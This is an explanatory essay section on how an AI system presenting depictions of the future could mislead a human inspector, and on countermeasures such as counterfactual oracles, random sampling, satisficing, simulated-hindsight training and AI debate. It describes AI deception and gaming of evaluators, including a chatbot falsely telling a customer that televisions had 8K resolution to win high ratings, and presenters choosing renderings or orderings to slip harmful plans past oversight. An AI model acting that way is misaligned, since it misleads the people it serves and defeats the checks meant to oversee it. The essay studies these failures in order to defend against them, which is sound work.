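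One skill they discuss would be useful to anyone watching films of the future. If a society has a 1% chance of nuclear war each year, and the years are independent, its chance of at least one war in a century is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63.4%

People tend to underestimate how quickly small yearly risks add up. If a society has a 1% chance of war in any given year, an accurate film of one randomly chosen year would show no war 99% of the time, and a viewer who can't work out the combined risk may take the peaceful year as typical of the century.

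Suppose a team of specialists catches half the bad plans that would otherwise have convinced the mayor. The share of bad plans that convince her falls from 75% to 37.5%, and the chance that a convincing plan is good rises from 11% to 19%. The team is worth paying for, but about four out of five approvals would still be mistakes.

### Can a short-range record stand in for the outcome?

The mayor could hire people, or choose a presenter, with a good record on questions that have already been settled. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes why this is hard for the largest risks, where feedback on accuracy is slow and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. A review published by the grant-maker Coefficient Giving points out that testing long-range forecasting properly would mean waiting at least ten years for each result. The review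 looked for studies of old forecasts instead, and found only a few, all with serious limitations.

When decisions are irreversible, the record is incomplete as well as slow to build. The town moves only once, so the mayor never sees how the rejected plans would have gone and can't count the good ones she turned down. If a civilisation approves a plan that destroys it, nobody will be left to record the mistake.

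The 2022 tournament directly tested whether short-range accuracy identifies the people to trust about the long run. Correlations between participants' accuracy on settled questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. The long-range estimates may still have value, but the record so far can't help anyone choose between them. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion with incentives to persuade barely moved either group.

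A good general forecasting record can also hide a weakness in the field that matters. Specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, but on four measures of AI progress, the specialists had given an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and the superforecasters only 9.7%. The specialists gave an 8.6% chance, and the superforecasters 2.3%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. An inspector who picked advisers purely on their past scores would have picked the superforecasters.

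The 25-year forecasts are more encouraging. Tetlock and colleagues found that accuracy fell faster as forecasts looked further ahead on topics where specialists had no advantage even at short range. A five-year record might therefore show which parts of a depiction deserve some trust at 25 years. But they chose questions that forecasters had a fair chance of answering, about things that change slowly and for known reasons, while a mayor or a Last Judge would most want help with futures in which a great deal has changed. They also warn that their samples were small and their forecasters rushed.

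An AI presenter could build a record much faster than a person, by making thousands of forecasts that can be checked within a year. The record would be good evidence that the presenter can predict and that it reports its predictions honestly when someone will check them. It would be weaker evidence about the presenter's depiction of 2060, because a presenter that states what it expects and one that states whatever the mayor will find believable could have identical records on every question she can check. Easy questions couldn't separate the vault's two reporters for the same reason.

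## Which ways of showing futures reduce the pressure on the inspector?

The mayor can't rely on her own skill, her experts or the presenter's record to tell whether a film is misleading. But before she watches, whoever sets up the inspection can reward the presenter differently, tell it less, restrict what it selects, simulate the consequences of its advice, give it an opponent or ban the music. Each change takes some pressure off her, though it usually also deprives her of information she would have liked.

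### A presenter that gains nothing from being read

Armstrong's counterfactual oracle removes the incentive to influence the reader. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a procedure that would work like this for a forecast of the town's population in 2040:

1. The oracle writes down a number, and a random draw decides what happens to it.
2. Usually, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and people then read the number.
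3. Occasionally, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system waits until 2040, compares the number with the census and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

The reward is therefore

reward = E × score

where E is 1 if the answer was erased and 0 if people read it. The score could be minus the squared error, which is highest on average when the oracle gives its honest expectation. An answer designed to sway the mayor earns nothing extra, because the oracle only earns a reward when she doesn't see the answer.

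*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) shows this with a causal graph. An ordinary question-answering system can raise its reward by changing what readers do, because their actions change the world and the world determines whether the answer was right. The counterfactual oracle has no complete path from persuasion to reward, because its reward doesn't depend on the answer when people read it, and the answer doesn't affect the world when nobody does.

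Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. If nobody read a prediction, the company earned a fixed amount. If people read it, the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the predicted profit. The network's error fell to zero on unread predictions but not on the ones people read. For example, a company that would have earned 6 if nobody read the prediction earned 7.8 when people read a prediction of 6. A prediction of 10.5 would have come true, but the design did not reward the network for making it.

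Whether this error matters depends on the question. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions they can stop from coming true. If the oracle predicts that the wells will run dry if nobody is warned, the mayor can build somewhere else, and the prediction will have been useful because it helped the town avoid the shortage.

For other questions, it is wrong to describe the world in which nobody reads the answer. Heitzig (2026) makes this objection in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, arguing that people consult oracles in order to be influenced by them. He worries that several answers may each come true once announced, which lets the oracle choose among them. In his example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will also read the answer. Predictions of 10%, 80%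 and 90% would each be self-fulfilling, so an oracle that picks one is deciding what happens to her company.

Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of values fixed by a rule, so it has no choice about what to report. The rule selects the smallest set that stays correct however the reader narrows it down. In the startup example, where the chance of success would be 40% if the oracle gave no answer, the set contains only values from 10% to 40% and misses both optimistic outcomes. A variant that must include every self-fulfilling answer gives 10% to 90%. That range doesn't mislead the founder, but it won't help her much in deciding whether to quit her job. The proposal is a mathematical construction and assumes the oracle can already estimate how people would react to each possible answer.

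The counterfactual oracle's larger drawback is that someone has to act even when its answer is erased. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if doctors test the treatment after an erasure. For the mayor, this might mean moving the town without anyone having read the forecast. She also couldn't ask a second oracle after an erasure, because the first would predict that people would read the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the model of the world that the system uses for planning. Users then see every answer, but the quality of the answers depends on that model.

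Both versions also need an answer that can be scored. We can check a population forecast against a census, but no automatic system can check whether a film conveys what living in the town is like. The mayor would get a table of honestly reported numbers, and anyone who turned it into a film would again be a presenter.

### Telling the presenter less

Designers may not know whether a presenter has a harmful incentive. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, ask how much information to give an AI that might be perfectly aligned with its user or trying to do as much damage as possible.

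In their medical example, 40 in 100 patients need a risky treatment. The doctor gains a point for treating someone who needs it, loses a point for treating someone who doesn't, and scores 0 for not treating a patient. Without further information, she does best by treating nobody, for a total score of 0.

She then gives the AI an attribute that divides the patients into groups of 40 and 60, and asks how it relates to the need for treatment. In the best case, the 40 are exactly the patients who need treatment and the AI reports this, so she scores 40. In the worst case, the same 40 need treatment, but the AI reports that none of them do and that two-thirds of the other 60 do. This matches the total of 40 she already knew, so she can't detect the lie. She treats the 60 who don't need it and scores −60. If she weighs only these two extremes, she should share the attribute only when she is more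 than 60% confident that the AI is aligned.

A presenter could pass the same sort of check with a false account of the town. If the mayor knows that a fifth of households will lose their income, a film that shows the right number of households losing it, but the wrong ones, will match her figures.

Fudenberg and Liang suggest giving the AI attributes that single out small groups. If 25% of patients need treatment and the attribute separates 1% of all patients from the rest, a hostile AI can cause the doctor to mistreat at most 1%. An honest AI can't help more than that 1% either. The protection is weaker when about half the patients need treatment, because the AI can then get her to treat either the 1% or the 99%. Similarly, the mayor could let the presenter advise her on one district and decide about the others herself.

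This result is purely theoretical, and a presenter that seeks approval fits neither of the two types it covers. Such a presenter would tell the truth about a good plan.

The mayor could also withhold information about herself. A presenter with no record of which plans she approved before will find it harder to tailor a film to her. This may not relieve much pressure, since personal information added only 0.4 points to the persuasive effect of chatbots in the large British trials. But she loses little by doing this, because a system can forecast groundwater without data on her preferences.

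### Taking the choice of scenes away

Random sampling removes the presenter's control over which households appear. Three thriving households justified 77% confidence in the mayor's plan when they were drawn at random, but only 32% when the presenter picked them. She should draw the random numbers herself after the presenter has finished the simulation. Otherwise, the presenter could keep drawing until it got a favorable sample.

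Small random samples often miss rare disasters. If a plan ruins one household in 100, a random sample of three will include no ruined household 97% of the time. The mayor would need to look at 299 random households for a 95% chance of seeing at least one that was ruined, whereas an honest presenter could have shown her one directly.

She could instead fix the views before anyone drafts a plan, for example the same six streets, a school and a clinic, in January and in July. That makes plans easy to compare, but anyone who knows the list can design a plan that spends the town's money on those six streets. It would be safer to fix only the kinds of view in advance and pick the locations at random once the plans are written. Even then, the list may leave out something nobody thought of, such as the wells.

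Restricting the views achieves little if the presenter can keep submitting new renderings. Suppose each rendering of a bad plan has an independent 20% chance of convincing the mayor. The plan then has a 49% chance of getting through within three attempts and an 89% chance within ten. A limit of one rendering per plan would keep the chance at 20%, but some good plans would fail because their only rendering was clumsy.

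Yudkowsky suggested a limit of this kind for the programmers of a coherent extrapolated volition. If they rejected the first outcome, they could try other reasonable designs, but only about three in all. He described this as 1.6 bits of influence over the future (log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6). He thought people should be extremely reluctant to go through sixteen designs, which would take four bits, and that a failed first try meant they needed to rethink their whole strategy.

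He was worried about programmers searching for a future that suited them, but the limit also restrains selection for appeal. It removes most of the harm of searching, along with most of the benefit. In the earlier search in which attractive plans tended to be worse, the winner of 1,000 was 0.6 points below average quality, while the winner of three would be only about 0.2 below. When quality and appeal were independent and equally variable, the winner of 1,000 was 2.3 points above average, and the winner of three would be only 0.6 above.

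It also has to cover the whole search, because a presenter that privately compares a million plans and shows the mayor the three it ranks highest has done nearly all the selecting before she sees anything.

### Accepting a good-enough world

In *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, Armstrong proposed ways to search without rewarding extreme scores. In one, called satisficing, people define an acceptable world as one they would judge to be "pretty cool" or even "really great", then choose at random among the worlds that qualify. Siren worlds, which look irresistible while hiding terrible suffering, might score higher than anything else, but they would be a tiny minority of the acceptable worlds.

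He also considered taking the best of a thousand random worlds. A sample that small would almost certainly contain no siren world, but it probably wouldn't contain a good world either. He guessed that finding a good one might take at least a trillion random worlds.

A third option was to restrict the search to worlds that depend on decisions people actually face. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions, such as which of 25 AIs to switch on, lead to 2²⁵ (about 33 million) possible worlds. Armstrong thought these were much more likely to include an acceptable world than 33 million random ones. His crucial condition was that none of the AIs was trying to satisfy the inspection criteria.

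A participant in the online discussion questioned why lowering the threshold should help. Suppose A is how good a world really is and B is how well it scores on people's criteria. The world with the highest B probably isn't the world with the highest A, but that doesn't mean it has a lower A than a random world that passes an easier test. If B is people's best estimate of A, the world with the highest B should still have the highest expected A.

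Armstrong replied that a world with an extreme B has probably diverted effort from A. In his example, a world that grows as many bananas (B) as it can will probably have no room left for apples (A). If there is no such trade-off, the objection still holds.

Armstrong also argued that a limited random search could find acceptable worlds while avoiding much rarer dangerous ones. If one world in 10¹⁰⁰ is acceptable and one in 10¹²⁰ is a siren or marketing world, people who searched 10¹⁰² random worlds could expect to find about 100 acceptable ones and would almost certainly find no dangerous ones. The objector answered that the proportion of dangerous worlds is the same however many worlds people look at. Armstrong replied that the number matters because people would choose the top-scoring world, so a single siren world in the search would win.

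The effect is easier to see with less extreme numbers. Suppose one world in 1,000 is acceptable, one in a million is a siren world, and siren worlds always get the highest score.

| How people choose | Chance of choosing a siren world | Chance of finding nothing acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,000 random worlds | 0.1% | 37% |
| Best of 5,000 | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Best of 5 million | 99% | 0% |
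| First world that passes | 0.1% | 0% |

The last method came from another participant, and Armstrong agreed that it was better than his own small search. It works well because it doesn't involve comparing worlds, so a siren world's higher score gives it no advantage. The drawback is that people settle for an acceptable world when the next one might have been much better.

The table assumes that siren worlds are rarer than acceptable ones, but nobody knows whether they are. It also assumes that the worlds arrive in random order. If a hostile AI chooses the order, the first world that passes will be a siren world. Satisficing therefore helps people who would otherwise search too hard, but it doesn't protect them from an AI that has already searched for a siren world to show them.

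### Simulated hindsight

A depiction can also reduce the pressure on the inspector. People who rate an adviser straight after a conversation have to guess how its advice will turn out, and the adviser has just been influencing that guess. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) removes the guess by showing evaluators a simulated outcome before asking for a rating.

They distinguish two ways to value a piece of advice. Its foresight value is how well the user expects things to go, given what she believes after the conversation. Its hindsight value is how well things go according to a separate model of the world. A chatbot can raise the foresight value by making false promises, but not the hindsight value, as long as the world model doesn't take the chatbot's claims as input. That model may still be inaccurate for other reasons.

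The simulation has to run long enough for the consequences to appear. Liang and colleagues prove that stopping it after N steps changes the comparison between two advisers by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) ÷ (1 − γ)

where γ is how much each step counts relative to the one before. If the steps are years, rewards range from 0 to 1 and γ is 0.9, the possible error is about 3.1 after 10 years and 0.05 after 50. The formula covers only what happens after the simulation stops, not mistakes the simulator makes along the way.

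The experiments used chatbots that advised on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each setting, a simulated user chose one of three options or none. Each option had a price and eight features, such as a television's resolution. Only the chatbot could see the full table of features. Choosing nothing scored 0, and choosing an option that failed the user's requirement scored −1. A suitable choice scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable option.

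Another language model played the user and gave the feedback. In the shopping experiment, one chatbot trained on immediate ratings reached an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the true value of users' choices fell to −0.71. In one example, a chatbot trained this way told a customer who needed 8K resolution that two televisions had it, though neither did. Training on hindsight feedback lowered the average rating to 0.41 but raised the true value to 0.18. In the restaurant and course settings, immediate feedback also raised satisfaction while lowering true value, and hindsight feedback improved both the advice and its results.

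Liang and colleagues then tested shopping chatbots on 200 people. Participants asked about an item's features and price, decided whether to buy it, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the item met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again.

| Result | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
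| Rating once buyers knew the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the choice, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People could not tell the two chatbots apart when they made their decisions. The difference appeared only once they knew what they had bought.

This is the best evidence here that showing consequences can improve judgement, but it is indirect. The people in the study never saw a simulated future before deciding. The simulations were used in training the chatbot, and the judge they helped was a language model. The human buyers learned only one fact about a product afterwards. That fact could be checked against a table of features, but a town's future can't be.

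The method's success also depends on the simulator not being rewarded for the rating. When Liang and colleagues used the chatbot's own model as the simulator, the true value was 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the larger simulator and −0.71 for immediate feedback. A weak simulator can therefore be good enough, but they didn't test what would happen if training also rewarded the simulator for the evaluator's approval.

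Their theory suggests that the benefit would disappear if the simulator were rewarded for high ratings. It would learn to show happy customers, and the evaluator would again be rating a promise. Keeping the conversation out of the simulator's input wouldn't prevent this, because the bias would come from its training. Developers would have to exclude the simulator from training on ratings, or train it only on observed outcomes.

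Even an independent simulator has errors, and an adviser can learn to use them without distorting the simulation. If the simulator always ignores groundwater, plans with bad wells will get better ratings than they deserve, and training will favour an adviser that recommends those plans.

For the mayor, this supports checking the presenter's claims against a film made by a separate system that gains nothing from her approval. It doesn't support using a film the presenter made itself.

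### Two presenters who disagree

An opponent can show what a presenter left out. In AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two systems argue for different answers and a person decides which one won. If one shows the mayor three thriving households, the other has a reason to show her the seven that aren't thriving.

The first experiments with people found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Alicia Parrish and colleagues (2022) gave people who hadn't read a whole passage one written argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. The arguments didn't make them more accurate, although well-chosen extracts from the passage did. Adding rebuttals in a follow-up didn't help either.

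Judges did better with longer debates. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) had human debaters argue in front of judges who could read only quoted parts of the passage. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing from a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as the debaters. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% when they had neither the passage nor any arguments. Making the debaters more persuasive helped judges find the truth, although judges usually become less accurate when a single presenter gets more persuasive.

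Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) found more mixed results in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, where the judges were also language models. Judges were more accurate with debate than with a single adviser assigned to a random side. They were also more accurate with debate than when answering alone if the debaters had a text the judge couldn't see, but the results varied on other kinds of task.

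Most of the clear successes of debate therefore come from questions about a text that the debaters can quote. An opponent can check an invented quotation against the text and answer a selective one by quoting the next line. Depictions of 2060 can't be checked this way, though two presenters could still check each other's claims about what their simulations contain, which would be better than hearing from only one. But if both used a simulator that leaves out groundwater, neither would bring up the wells. They could also leave the mayor with two well-made stories and no way to choose between them, as the economic models of competing persuaders predict.

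### Rules for the rendering

The strictest limit is not to render futures at all. Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a low-bandwidth oracle, which can only choose from a short list of answers that people have already judged safe. A list of plans or a yes-or-no answer can't include a scene such as a child thanking the mayor for her bedroom.

The answer can still influence what happens, because people do read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking questions where naming a possibility is enough to make it likely. They also warn against combining answers to get around the length limit. If people think that any five-bit message is safe, they might ask two oracles for five bits each and so choose among 1,024 answers. Two harmless halves could then form a dangerous message.

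Courts allow more, because jurors often need a picture to understand the evidence. In the mock-jury experiments, a neutral animation helped jurors use the physical evidence, but a partisan one led them to contradict it. Federal Rule of Evidence 107, which took effect in the United States in December 2024, covers illustrative aids such as diagrams and animations that help jurors understand evidence or argument. A judge may allow an aid unless the danger that it will mislead or unfairly prejudice the jury substantially outweighs its usefulness. The aid isn't evidence, and jurors normally can't have it with them while they deliberate.

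An inspection could copy that last restriction by having the mayor watch the film, hand it back and reach her verdict from the written forecast. She couldn't replay the best scenes, but she would still remember them. People who had been warned that a confession was fake still relied on it, so telling her that the film isn't evidence may not stop it from influencing her verdict.

A depiction offered as proof of what will happen needs a stricter test. In August 2025, the federal judiciary released a draft Rule 707 on machine-generated evidence for public comment. Under the draft, output offered without an expert witness would have to meet the standards for expert testimony, including sufficient data and reliable methods. A forecast of next year's rainfall might meet them, but a film of the town in 2060 would have trouble because nobody could show that the method had worked that far ahead before.

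Planners faced this problem long before generative AI. Stephen Sheppard's *Guidance for Crystal Ball Gazers* (2001) proposed a code of ethics for people who make images of future landscapes. Under the code, images should be accurate, representative, clear and engaging, and people should be able to access them and examine how they were made. In practice, this means showing typical views, disclosing likely errors and avoiding sales techniques.

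Some of these demands conflict. An image that shows uncertainty accurately may be too vague to be clear or engaging. The code also depends on a preparer who wants to follow it, or a client who can tell when the preparer hasn't. A rule against music is easy to enforce, but a presenter that has tested thousands of renderings can find an effective one that breaks no rule.

### Not looking

The mayor could refuse to see any depiction. Then no film could mislead her, and nothing in the simulation could manipulate her. But she would also lose the chance to notice a disaster that would be obvious on screen, such as a town with nobody in it.

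How much she loses depends on what happens if she doesn't look. In the earlier case of 1,000 plans, 100 are good, and a skilled presenter's depictions convince her that 80% of the good plans and 75% of the bad ones are good. If plans go ahead unless she objects, looking is worthwhile despite her unreliable judgment, because she stops 225 bad plans and 20 good ones. If nothing goes ahead without her approval, looking may be dangerous, because she lets through 675 bad plans and 80 good ones.

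Yudkowsky's general rule was to trust nothing until you see that it works better than you do. Under that rule, the programmers in his own proposal would have to establish that the AI was significantly better than they were at checking whether an AI works sensibly. They could test that on systems whose faults they already knew, without showing anyone a picture of the future. The mayor can likewise send someone to measure the groundwater instead of watching the film, but she won't learn from the measurement whether people would be happy there.
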